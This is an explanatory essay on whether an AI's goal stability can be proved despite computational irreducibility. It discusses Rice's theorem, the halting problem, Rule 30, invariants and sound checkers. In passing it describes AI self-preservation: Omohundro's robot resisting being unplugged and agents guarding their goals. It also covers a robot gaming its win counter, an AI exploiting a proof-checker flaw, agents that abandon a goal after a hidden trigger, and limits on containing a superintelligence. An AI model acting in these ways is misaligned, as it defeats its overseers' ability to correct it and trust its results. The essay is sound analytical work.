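# Can an AI's goals be proved stable if its behaviour is computationally irreducible?

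## What would it mean to guarantee that an AI's goals stay stable?

Goal stability means that an AI system keeps the same goal as it runs, as it learns, and as people or the system itself rewrite its code. Some researchers argue that nobody can prove this of a highly capable system. They reason that some programs are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds their state after n steps substantially faster than running the n steps, and that no algorithm can decide what every program will do. Others reply that these results only rule out a checker that works for every program, and leave open whether goal stability can be proved for a particular system.

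Several researchers argue that AI safety or alignment cannot be guaranteed. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sorted dozens of impossibility theorems by type and concluded that those about deduction rule out any 100% guarantee of security. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do any intellectual task a human can) must be able to run any computation, that its behaviour will therefore be irreducible, and that fully aligning it with human values is mathematically impossible. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that verifiably safe AGI is "not an engineering target deferred by current limitations", because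 the generality that makes a system an AGI also makes it impossible to certify.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, call this kind of inference "a misreading of what undecidability is about". No single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but that doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe.

The two sides' detailed positions are closer than this suggests. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment, and claims only that no algorithm can extend that verification to whatever the system turns itself into next. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) grants that the theorems do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Much of the dispute is therefore about what a promise of stable goals covers and what evidence would support it.

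### Three readings of "the same goal"

Suppose a program runs a warehouse. It receives orders, sends robots to collect the goods, and adjusts its own planning routines every night based on that day's work. Its designers stored a description of its goal in a file: ship every order, and never send a robot into an aisle where a person is working. Does the program still have that goal a year later?

On the simplest reading, the *text reading*, a goal is stable if its stored description is unchanged. Anyone can check that by comparing today's file with the original, character by character, and the comparison always finishes with a clear answer. But the file's effect depends on how the planner uses it. Suppose one of the nightly adjustments makes the planner weigh the aisle rule against the cost of a late delivery, where before it treated the rule as absolute. The file is still identical, but on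 busy days robots now drive into occupied aisles. The check can also flag a change that makes no difference to behaviour. An engineer might translate the description into another programming language, changing nearly every character, and the warehouse would run exactly as before. Many AI systems also have no goal file to compare.

On the *behaviour reading*, the goal is stable if the program's behaviour continues to satisfy a specification, a precise statement of the property that the designers want to prove. For the warehouse, part of the specification could be that the program never sends a robot into an aisle that the sensors report as occupied, whatever orders and sensor readings come in and however long it runs. This is a semantic property, meaning a property of what a program computes and not of how its code is written. Gumbau Mezquita contrasts a program's safety, which depends on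 what the program does, with whether its description has at most 100 states, which can be checked by counting. Two programs that compute the same thing share all their semantic properties, even if their code looks nothing alike. Comparing goal files can't establish whether a program has such a property, and by Rice's theorem, from 1953, no checker can decide, for all programs, any semantic property that some programs have and others lack.

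On the *outcome reading*, the goal is stable if the system keeps bringing about the intended outcome in the world, which for the warehouse's owners and staff is presumably that parcels arrive and nobody gets hurt. A proof about the program cannot guarantee this on its own. If a dirty sensor misses someone crouching by a shelf, a robot can run into them even though the program satisfies its specification. A proof about outcomes also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the environment that covers what the sensors detect, how often they fail, how long a robot takes to stop and where people walk. The conclusion is only as good as that description. Kang and Kim make the same point about safety proofs in general. Such proofs assume, but do not establish, that their definitions capture what people mean by safety and that the system on paper matches the one in use.

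An AI's behaviour can fail to produce the intended outcome even when its hardware works correctly. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to maximise the number in the register, it doesn't need to play chess, because a small sub-program can increment the register. The warehouse has the same weakness if its specification only requires every order to be marked as shipped in the database. Omohundro's remedy was to state the goal in terms of what one wants to happen in the world. That seems right, but any proof about the goal then depends on a world model.

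### Where the idea comes from

Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave that talk in 2008 to present his paper *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would try to keep its goals as they are. An agent that considers rewriting itself judges the result by its present utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is. A future self with different goals will usually score very badly. Omohundro's example was an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its goal to burning them, so that it destroys what it used to value.

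The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea goal-content integrity, which is now its usual name. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He credited Omohundro with the underlying idea and restricted it to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. Subgoals ought to change all the time. A warehouse program, for example, should drop a route when a pallet blocks the aisle. Bostrom and Omohundro also list exceptions. An agent might take on a new goal to make its promises credible to others, for instance, or discard a part of its utility function that takes a lot of storage and hardly ever matters.

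An agent can have a reason to keep its goal and still fail to keep it, so none of this guarantees stability. Omohundro worried that self-modifications could subtly alter a system's goals, and therefore expected such systems to study themselves very carefully before changing anything. An agent would also have a motive to keep its goal whether that goal was good or bad, so stability is worth having only if the designers have got the goal right. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win games without power.

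### Programs, Turing machines and proofs

An algorithm is a step-by-step method that a machine can follow without judgement. A program is an algorithm written in a language that a computer can run.

To prove things about all programs at once, mathematicians use a simplified computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes it as having a tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its program is a finite table of rules that gives, for each combination of state and symbol, the symbol to print, the direction to move and the state to enter next. One of the encyclopedia's examples has two states. In state A the machine prints 0, moves right and switches to state B; in state B it prints 1, moves right and switches back to A. Starting from a blank tape, it prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and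 so on for ever.

The tape never runs out and the machine may take as long as it needs. These assumptions are deliberately generous, because if a machine with unlimited memory and time can't solve a problem, no real computer can. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that for every computable problem, some Turing machine computes the answer. This applies to modern AI too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI agent as a trained model plus the code that runs it. Together these form a finite string of bits, so the agent is a program, though it may never stop.

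A formal proof is a chain of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) counted a proof as formal if it was detailed enough, in a precise enough system, for a computer to check. Checking a finished proof is routine and always ends, but finding one may take ingenuity or luck, and the search may never end.

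As a very small example, we can prove that the two-state machine never prints two 1s in a row. It prints 1 only in state B, and from B it always goes to A, where it prints 0. This argument would be easy to write out formally, and it covers an endless run without anyone having to run the machine.

### What a checker can decide

A yes-or-no question about a class of cases is decidable if a single algorithm answers it correctly for every case and always finishes. For example, whether a whole number is prime is decidable. A question is undecidable if no such algorithm exists. Turing found the classic example, which is whether a given Turing machine will ever print a certain symbol.

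Both words apply to questions about a class of machines. The two-state machine prints a 1 at its second step, so "will it ever print a 1?" is easy to answer for that machine, even though the general question is undecidable. Kang and Kim's reply to the pessimists depends on this distinction between a class and a single machine.

Suppose an automatic checker sits between the warehouse program's nightly adjustments and the live system, and approves or rejects each new version. The checker is sound if it never approves a version that lacks the property in question, and complete if it never rejects one that has it. Moser and colleagues, who study such checkers for self-improving agents, take soundness to mean no false approvals and completeness to mean that the checker blocks no genuine progress.

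A checker can easily be sound by rejecting every version, or complete by approving every version. But a checker that is sound, complete and always reaches a verdict would be an algorithm that decides the property. So if the property is undecidable, any checker will approve some bad versions, reject some good ones, or sometimes fail to reach a verdict. A guarantee requires soundness, so the practical concern is how many good versions the checker rejects.

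### Proofs, tests and probability estimates

A test is one run on one input. If a robot enters an occupied aisle in a single test, that disproves the claim that it never does. Passing a test shows only that the robot stayed out during that run, and Kang and Kim stress that no finite list of passed tests covers every input and every number of steps.

We can also try to estimate the probability of a violation from the same record. If the warehouse program has run for 10,000 simulated days without a violation, standard statistics puts the chance of a violation on any given day below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But at a rate of 0.03% a day, the chance of at least one violation in ten years is about two in three. The calculation also assumes that each day is an independent draw from the same distribution. A program that adjusts itself every night breaks that assumption, which is a problem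 because goal stability is largely a question about programs that change.

A proof covers every run, including the ones nobody thought to test. Lamport's main example has two processes running in parallel, one putting messages into a buffer of limited size and the other taking them out. Either may take the next step, so the number of possible orderings is enormous. He proved that the first process never puts a message into a full buffer by finding conditions that hold at the start and that no single step of either process can break. The same argument works in the warehouse if the messages are pallets and the buffer is a loading bay.

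Proofs also have weak points, since a proof does not establish its own premises. Besides the definitions and the match with the real system, Kang and Kim point out that the program that checks the proof may have a bug and that the axioms may contradict each other. Such bugs occur in practice. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several flaws, one of which an AI agent had already used to derive a falsehood.

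### Safety and liveness properties

The warehouse goal has two parts, which Lamport named safety and liveness properties, and they differ greatly in how they can be proved. A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as the program sending a robot into an aisle that the sensors report as occupied. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as every order shipping. "Safety" is a technical term and need not involve danger. For example, it is also a safety property that the two-state machine never prints two 1s in a row.

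In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally distinguished safety properties from liveness properties. If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. A liveness property can still be satisfied later, whatever has happened so far. They also proved that every property of a program's runs, as they define the term, combines one safety property with one liveness property.

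A goal will usually need both safety and liveness properties. A warehouse program that does nothing endangers no one, but it also ships no parcels. Pérez-Acle (2026) points out in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that the two also differ in what an observer can learn by watching. Someone who watches for long enough will see any violation of a safety property, but can never confirm by watching that no violation will come. Watching can neither confirm nor refute a liveness property, because an order that has waited a year might still ship tomorrow, and the next order might never ship even after a thousand prompt shipments. A deadline removes part of the difficulty. "Every order ships within two days" is a safety property, because a missed deadline happens at a definite moment and no later shipment can undo it.

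## Does computational irreducibility rule out proofs about a system?

Nobody can watch a program for ever, so knowing that it will never break a rule requires reasoning about its behaviour in advance. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that this is often hopeless. He calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict it "except by going through almost as many steps of computation" as the system does.

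Many systems have shortcuts. Wolfram gives the example of an idealised planet, whose position at any future date can be calculated directly from a formula. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) uses the example of bacteria that divide once per generation. A program that adds one new cell for each existing cell needs over a million additions to count the bacteria after 20 generations. A program that doubles the total each generation needs 20 steps, and one that calculates 2<sup>20</sup> by repeated squaring needs five multiplications. The first program is reducible because much faster programs give the same answer.

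### Rule 30

Wolfram's best-known candidate for a system without a shortcut is Rule 30. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to the same local rule. In Rule 30 the cells form a single row, and each is black (1) or white (0). A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
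|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell's next colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Wolfram explains in Pioneer Works' *Picture This* that he chose the name because the bottom line, read as a binary number, is 30. There are 256 such rules, one for each way of filling in the bottom line.

If the first row has a single black cell, the next rows are 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The column under the original cell starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and then looks like a series of coin tosses. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones among the column's first billion cells, which is about as even as a fair coin would give.

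In that 2019 announcement, he offered prizes for answers to three questions about the column. One is whether finding the nth cell takes at least about n steps of work. Running the rule takes about n² cell updates, and *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) notes that any faster method would already be of interest. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem, all three questions were still open in October 2026, so nobody has proved that the standard example of an irreducible system is irreducible.

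Wolfram's general claim is also a conjecture. In the book's online edition at Wolfram Science, he writes that he "strongly" suspects that systems which look complex but have a shortcut are very rare. He bases this on the many simple programs he has examined, which are decent evidence about simple programs but not a proof.

### A formal definition and a related theorem

To prove anything about irreducibility, we need a more exact definition. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that the definition can't just require every method of predicting a system to pass through the same states as the system. A program could compute a slightly altered version of each state and correct the last one at the end. It wouldn't pass through the same states, but it wouldn't be a shortcut either.

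Zwirn and Delahaye's definition allows for this. Take a function f, where f(n) might be the nth row of a cellular automaton. Let T(n) be the time needed by the most efficient machine that computes f(n) by writing out f(1), f(2) and so on in order. Its average time per step is then T(n)/n. They call f irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) for all n also produces, in order, intermediate data from which one fixed program can extract each earlier value. The extraction time must become negligible compared with T(n)/n as n grows.

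They then prove that no machine can compute an irreducible function more than a constant factor faster than T(n). Suppose a machine M computes f(n). We can modify M to pause at each stage and extract the current value. Each of the n extractions takes negligible time compared with T(n)/n, so together they take negligible time compared with T(n). The modified machine writes out all the values in order, so it needs at least about T(n) steps. Because the extractions add so little time, M must also need at least about T(n) steps.

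Zwirn and Delahaye did not prove that any specific function meets the definition. They left this as an open problem and listed Rule 30, the factorials and the nth prime number among the candidates.

The nearest proved result is the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems necessarily take a long time to solve. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps, where n is now the length of the input, but not in about n² steps. The proof constructs such a problem. The input is the text of a program, and the task is to run that program on its own text for a limited number of steps and then give the opposite answer. Any program that takes only about n² steps gives the wrong answer when its input is its own text.

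Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal machine, one that runs any program given to it, by more than a factor of roughly log² n. No single method can therefore predict every program much faster than the program runs. This doesn't show whether Rule 30 or any particular AI system can be predicted faster, because the hard problem in the proof is artificial. Even a universal system can be easy to predict from some starting points. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, another of the 256 rules, can carry out any computation, but if its first row is entirely white, every later row is white too.

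### Slow to compute or impossible to decide

Irreducibility concerns only how much work it takes to compute a system's state after n steps. That state is always computable, because we can run the system for n steps. We may get the answer before the original system reaches that state by running a copy on a faster computer.

Questions about a system can be undecidable when they have no time limit. We can find out whether a cell in Rule 110 is black at step 1,000 by running the system for 1,000 steps. Running it may never tell us whether a particular pattern will appear, because a pattern that hasn't appeared yet might still appear later. Since Rule 110 can run any program, no algorithm can answer every question of this kind about it.

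Computational irreducibility and undecidability can occur separately. Suppose we join 100 cells into a ring and run Rule 30 on them. The ring has only 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, so we could decide whether any pattern ever appears by running it until a state repeats, though this might take up to about 10<sup>30</sup> steps. Conversely, a fast formula for the nth state of a system wouldn't by itself tell us whether a pattern ever appears, since there are infinitely many values of n to try.

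Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls irreducibility "a sharpening of Gödel's theorem", the result that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. The two limits are connected, since both arise in systems that can run any program, but the difference between them matters for goal stability. Predicting an irreducible system exactly takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't follow that every statement about the system's whole future is hard to prove, let alone impossible.

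### Wolfram on AI

In an interview excerpted in the post *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, the podcaster Joe Walker suggested to Wolfram that irreducibility must make a mathematical definition of alignment impossible. Wolfram agreed, but first gave reasons that had little to do with computation. He said that people and cultures aspire to different things and that no ethical question can be separated from all the others.

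When discussing rules for AIs, he argued from irreducibility that people who write a system of constraints are wrong to conclude that they know everything that will happen, because "There will always be an unexpected consequence." He had been considering whether to let ChatGPT run the code it writes on his own computer, where it might log into his accounts and send emails. But if he forbade it to modify any file, it could no longer do many useful things. He tentatively proposed writing down a couple of hundred possible principles, such as "An AI must always have an owner", and letting people choose among them.

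Wolfram also holds that irreducible systems are never irreducible in every respect. In Walker's full interview, *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm*, Wolfram describes "an infinite number of pockets of computational reducibility", where we can work out what a system will do without running every step. He thinks science is possible because scientists mostly study these pockets.

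Parts of Rule 30's pattern can be predicted without running every step. Take the diagonals parallel to the pattern's right edge, which move one cell to the right with each new row. The cells on the edge itself are always black, and those just inside it alternate between black and white. Further in, each cell depends on the previous cell of its own diagonal and on the two neighbouring diagonals nearer the edge. If those two repeat every p rows, the new diagonal repeats every p or 2p rows. So every diagonal repeats forever, with a period that is a power of two. Anyone who knows a diagonal's repeating pattern can find its trillionth cell without running a trillion steps. This doesn't help with the centre column, which crosses to a new diagonal at every row. The periods also grow quickly, and Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler gives 4,194,304 rows for the 54th diagonal.

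The unexpected consequences Wolfram mentions needn't break a constraint. The warehouse program might send robots along routes that no one foresaw and still never send one into an occupied aisle. Proving the aisle rule doesn't require us to know everything that will happen. But sometimes an unexpected consequence obeys the constraints and is still bad, because whoever wrote the constraints didn't think of it. That is a serious problem that a proof can't fix, but it comes from the specification and would exist even if the program were easy to predict.

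Irreducibility came up again in November 2024, when Wolfram discussed AI risk on a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. According to the summary of MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that the danger comes mainly from the difficulty of alignment and from AI systems developing goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram questioned whether AI systems would necessarily become goal-directed in the way Yudkowsky fears. They disagree about which goals AI systems will end up with, and either man could be right whether or not irreducible systems allow proofs.

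### Proving something about a system that nobody can predict

We can prove that a system has a property without working out which states the system will reach. The usual method is to find an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so it is always true. Lamport's buffer proof uses conditions of this kind. The pessimistic argument that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues make about AGI has to assume that if nobody can predict a system, nobody can guarantee anything important about it.

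The right edge of Rule 30 gives a small example. The condition is that in row n, the cell n places to the right of the centre is black and every cell beyond it is white. Row 0 meets this condition because it has one black cell, at the centre. If row n meets it, the next cell out is white, with a black neighbour on its left and a white one on its right. The table turns 100 into 1, so that cell is black in row n + 1. Every cell beyond it is white with white neighbours, and the table turns 000 into 0, so those cells stay white. The condition therefore holds in every row.

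The part about the white cells is essential, because we couldn't work out the colour of the next edge cell just from knowing that the current one is black. This is typical of such proofs. Knowing that the property we care about holds at one step is often not enough to prove that it holds at the next, so we have to find a stronger condition that does persist from step to step, which is usually the hard part.

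One system that can carry out any computation is the billiard-ball cellular automaton, which the physicist Norman Margolus published in *Physics-Like Models of Computation* (1984). Each cell of its square grid is empty or holds one particle. At each step we divide the grid into two-by-two blocks and apply the same rule to every block. Before the next step we shift the division one cell diagonally, so that particles can pass between blocks.

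A block has four cells, each full or empty, so there are 16 cases:

| Particles in the block | Cases | What the rule does | Particles afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| One | 4 | Moves it to the diagonally opposite corner | 1 |
| Two, diagonally opposite | 2 | Moves both to the other diagonal | 2 |
| Two, side by side | 4 | Nothing | 2 |
| Three | 4 | Nothing | 3 |
| Four | 1 | Nothing | 4 |

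A lone particle travels in a straight diagonal line because after each shift it is in the starting corner of a new block. Particles that meet can deflect each other, and fixed clusters act as mirrors. Margolus showed that, in a suitable layout, these collisions act as logic gates, with a particle on a path representing a 1 and an empty path representing a 0. A large enough layout can therefore carry out any computation. So no algorithm can decide, for every layout we could describe, whether a particle will ever reach a chosen cell.

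Now we can prove that the number of particles never changes. Suppose there are k particles at the start.

1. At any step, every cell belongs to exactly one block, so the total is the sum of the numbers in the blocks.
2. The table shows that the rule leaves the number in each block unchanged, in all 16 cases. The total after the step is therefore still k.
3. Shifting the division regroups the cells but moves no particles, so the total is k when the next step begins.
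4. By induction, the total is k after every step.

An unlimited computation may need an infinite layout of mirrors. The number of particles is then not finite, but the same 16 cases still show that no step creates or destroys a particle.

The proof takes a few minutes and covers every layout, including those that run programs whose outcome nobody can predict. It works because it depends only on the local rule. So the fact that a system is unpredictable doesn't mean that nothing can be proved about it.

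Mathematicians have proved things even about the centre column of Rule 30. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) shows that if the first row has finitely many black cells, and at least one, the column can't stay the same colour for ever. The proof has to use something particular to Rule 30, because the same claim is false for Rule 90, which makes a cell black when exactly one of its neighbours is black. If a Rule 90 pattern starts with a white cell between two black ones and every other cell white, the middle cell stays white for ever because the pattern remains symmetrical around it. A similar question about Rule 30, whether the centre column ever starts repeating a longer pattern, is another of Wolfram's prize questions and remains open.

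### Predicting the large scale

Another way to avoid simulating every step is to ask for less detail. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tried this on all 256 of the simple one-row rules, in experiments published in 2004 and 2006. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks of N and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, using a fixed table to choose its colour. They then looked for a new rule that would run directly on the coarse cells.

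A coarsening counted as a success only if running the original rule for N steps and then coarsening the row gave the same result as coarsening the row first and applying the new rule once. This had to hold for every possible starting row, but a finite check is enough. In N steps, a block of N cells can be affected only by its own cells and those in the two neighbouring blocks, so it is enough to try every pattern of 3N cells. For blocks of five, there are 32,768 patterns.

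Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules. Tabatabaei Ghomi recounts that they could reduce Rule 110, for example, to Rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so even a system with that ability can have a large-scale description that is trivial to predict.

The reduced description can also tell us very little. One way to reduce Rule 110 to Rule 0 is to colour each block of five cells black if its cells are 01010 and white otherwise. Checking all 128 patterns of seven cells shows that Rule 110 never produces 01010, so every block after the first row is white. This is a proved fact about the whole future of a universal system, but it seems to have little use. Other reductions keep more information, but because some keep so little, the figure of 240 is not a count of the rules whose interesting behaviour is predictable.

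The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their versions with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. The method therefore failed on Rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example. The trick with 01010 can't work for Rule 30, because every finite pattern has a possible predecessor. Changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next colour, so we can reconstruct a previous row cell by cell from right to left. However, the search covered only small blocks, and larger ones might succeed.

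Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the coarse-graining results to argue that irreducibility rules out prediction only under extreme standards, where a prediction must cover every case, extend indefinitely into the future or be perfectly precise. Scientists don't hold weather forecasts to such standards, so an irreducible system can still be predictable in the ordinary sense. I think this is right about science, but it is less reassuring about safety. A guarantee of stable goals doesn't have to be perfectly precise, but it does have to cover every input and usually has to hold indefinitely.

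Israeli and Goldenfeld's method can support a proof because its coarse rules, though they leave out detail, hold exactly for every starting row, however long the system runs. An approximate forecast has no such guarantee. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram describes training a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour. The network continued the simple parts of the pattern correctly, but was often only "vaguely right" about the complex parts, and its errors grew once it made a mistake. One small network can't show that no shortcut exists, but even a network that was right 99.9% of the time wouldn't prove that some forbidden pattern never appears.

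### When the goal is not an invariant

This depends on finding a condition that we can prove and that also captures what we want. The particle count is easy to prove constant because it doesn't depend on what the particles compute. Two layouts with the same number of particles could run different programs, one pursuing a goal and the other working against it, and the count would stay constant in both.

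The warehouse's aisle rule is a better candidate because it concerns commands and sensor readings, which the designers can identify in the program. They could therefore look for a condition that every planning step preserves and that rules out sending a robot into an occupied aisle. "Ship every order" is harder because it is a liveness property, which an invariant alone can't prove. The designers would also need a measure of progress, such as the number of tasks left on an order, and a proof that it keeps falling until it reaches zero. The program may contain no quantity that corresponds to a goal like "act in the interests of the staff".

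A system can have infinitely many pockets of reducibility, as Wolfram says, without any of them giving us the fact we need to prove. Rule 30, for example, has infinitely many predictable diagonals, but nobody can predict its centre column. Wolfram makes a similar point about science, where researchers often have to study things that happen to be irreducible. Engineers are somewhat better off because they can build a system around a property they know how to prove. If they build the system first and look for a provable property afterwards, they may not find a suitable one.

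## What do the undecidability theorems show about checking goals?

No algorithm can correctly report, for every program, whether it will keep its goal, so engineers can't rely on one to avoid this risk. The proof is short. It's much less clear what this result means for any particular AI system, and several published arguments get that wrong.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, given the text of a program M and an input w, whether M halts on w, meaning that it eventually stops. No algorithm does this correctly for every M and w.

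To see why, suppose that a program called Halts always finishes and correctly reports whether a given program halts on a given input. We can then write a program Q that takes the text of any program P and uses Halts to find out whether P halts when given its own text. Q loops for ever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When Q is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halts reports, so Halts is wrong about Q. This contradicts our assumption, so Halts cannot exist. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem uses the same trick.

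Many cases are still easy. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) points out that the theorem still allows us to predict whether some programs halt. Programs that run for ever are the difficult ones, because running them never shows that they won't stop.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same difficulty affects almost every question about what programs compute. A program may loop forever on some inputs, so the function it computes may have no value for those inputs. Mathematicians call such a function partial. Gumbau Mezquita defines an alignment property as a set P of computable partial functions, which we can think of as the acceptable behaviours. The property is non-trivial if at least one computable partial function belongs to P and at least one doesn't.

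Rice's theorem states that if P is non-trivial, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes belongs to P.

The proof turns any halting question into a question about P. We first assume that the function of a program that loops on every input isn't in P. Since P is non-trivial, we can pick a program g whose function is in P. For any program M and input w, we write a new program that takes an input y, runs M on w, throws away the result and then runs g on y. If M halts on w, the new program computes the same function as g, so its function is in P. If M doesn't halt on w, the new program never outputs anything, so its function isn't in P. An algorithm that decided membership in P would therefore solve the halting problem. If the looping program's function is in P, we choose a g whose function isn't, and the new program's function is then in P exactly when M doesn't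 halt on w.

People often state Rice's theorem too loosely. Alfonseca and colleagues write that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, but the theorem covers only semantic properties. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe it as covering "any sufficiently complex property", but it applies to simple properties too. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it outputs 7 when given 3.

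Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input and return an output, whereas an AI agent keeps acting. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) therefore treats the agent and its environment as one computation, which takes a task and random numbers and returns a history of what happened, so that Rice's theorem applies. For goals, it is simpler to construct the hard-to-check agents directly.

### An agent that changes its goal if a program halts

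Let G be the warehouse's aisle rule, and let H be the goal of shipping everything as fast as possible, regardless of who is in the way. We assume we have a program for pursuing each goal, and that a system pursuing H would break the aisle rule under some sequence of orders and sensor readings.

For any program M and input w, we can write an agent A(M, w) that works like this:

- It starts with goal G, and with M ready to run on w.
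- At every step it acts on G as usual and also simulates one more step of M.
- If M halts, it deletes G and pursues H from then on.

We can now prove that no checker can decide, for every agent, whether it keeps G for ever.

1. Suppose that a checker C takes the text of any agent, always finishes, and correctly answers whether that agent keeps G for ever.
2. Given M and w, we write out the text of A(M, w). This is a mechanical job, and we don't have to run M to do it.
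3. If M never halts on w, the agent never switches. It keeps G for ever, so C answers yes.
4. If M halts on w after t steps, the agent pursues G for t steps and H afterwards. C answers no.
5. C's answer therefore tells us whether M halts on w. This works for every M and w, so C would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Testing wouldn't help much with such agents, because A(M, w) behaves perfectly until M halts. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with only five states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting. An agent built on that machine would follow the aisle rule for 47 million steps and then stop following it.

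Goal stability is also undecidable under the text reading. The agent A(M, w) deletes its goal exactly when M halts on w, so no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether the goal file will ever change.

The proof depends on asking whether the agent follows the rule for ever, and on agents having as much memory as the simulation needs. If the question is only whether an agent follows the aisle rule for its next million steps, and the agent can receive only finitely many different inputs at each step, a checker could try every possible sequence of inputs. The question is therefore decidable, though checking might take longer than the age of the universe.

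### For every checker, or for every agent?

The theorem shows that for every checker, there is an agent that the checker gets wrong. This does not imply that there is one agent that every checker gets wrong, just as every employee having a manager does not imply that they all have the same manager.

The second claim is false. If one checker always answers yes and another always answers no, one of them is right about any given agent, even though neither examines the agent. It therefore makes no sense to call a single yes-or-no question about a single agent undecidable. For a particular agent we want a proof, and the theorem doesn't establish whether one exists.

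Some agents in the construction can be proved to keep G forever. For example, let M be the two-state machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. M always has another instruction to follow, so it never halts, and the agent built on it therefore always keeps G.

For any checker C that always finishes, we can also construct an agent that C gets wrong. The agent pursues G while running C on its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees a program can do. If C's answer is that the agent keeps G for ever, the agent switches to H. Otherwise it sticks with G, so C is wrong either way. But anyone who reads the agent's code and waits for C's answer will know what the agent does. A second checker could therefore get this agent right, though it would be wrong about some other agent.

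### A checker that approves only on proof

We can always build a checker that is sound, meaning that it never approves an agent that will abandon G, if we don't require it to be right about every agent. We choose a formal system whose axioms are true and which can express statements about programs. The checker goes through every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and approves the agent if it finds a valid proof that the agent keeps G for ever. This search would be far too slow in practice, so the developers would have to supply the proof and the checker would only verify it.

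A checker of this kind always misses some good agents. Suppose it eventually approved every agent that keeps G. We could then solve the halting problem by running the checker on A(M, w) while running M on w. If M halts, we will see it halt, and if it doesn't, the agent keeps G and the checker eventually approves it. Either result settles whether M halts. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, some agents keep G for ever even though the formal system contains no proof of it. This is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

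If the checker also has to answer by a deadline, it must reject whatever it hasn't approved by then, including good agents whose proofs are too long to find in time.

We can keep improving a sound checker. If someone shows by other means that a rejected agent keeps G, we can add that agent to an approved list without making the checker unsound. The improved checker will still miss other agents that keep G, so no sound checker is the best possible.

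How much this matters depends on whether the checker misses the agents that developers want to build. The theorem shows that it must miss some agents, but not that useful or intelligent agents are especially likely to be among them.

### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to argue that total containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, is impossible in principle. They split containment into two functions. The first, Harm(R, D), decides whether running program R on input D would harm people, and the second runs R on D only if Harm returns "no".

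The proof that Harm can't exist uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs a Turing machine T on an input I and, if T halts, calls a procedure that harms people. HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T halts on I, so a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem. The proof is valid, and is essentially the goal-switching proof with harm in place of H.

Their conclusion depends heavily on how they define containment. A containment strategy must stop a program when there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise, so it needs a checker that is both sound and complete. Under this definition, a guard that blocks every program that hasn't been proved harmless doesn't count as containment, even if nobody ever gets hurt. They write that in the best case we must accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but all the errors could be harmless programs that were blocked.

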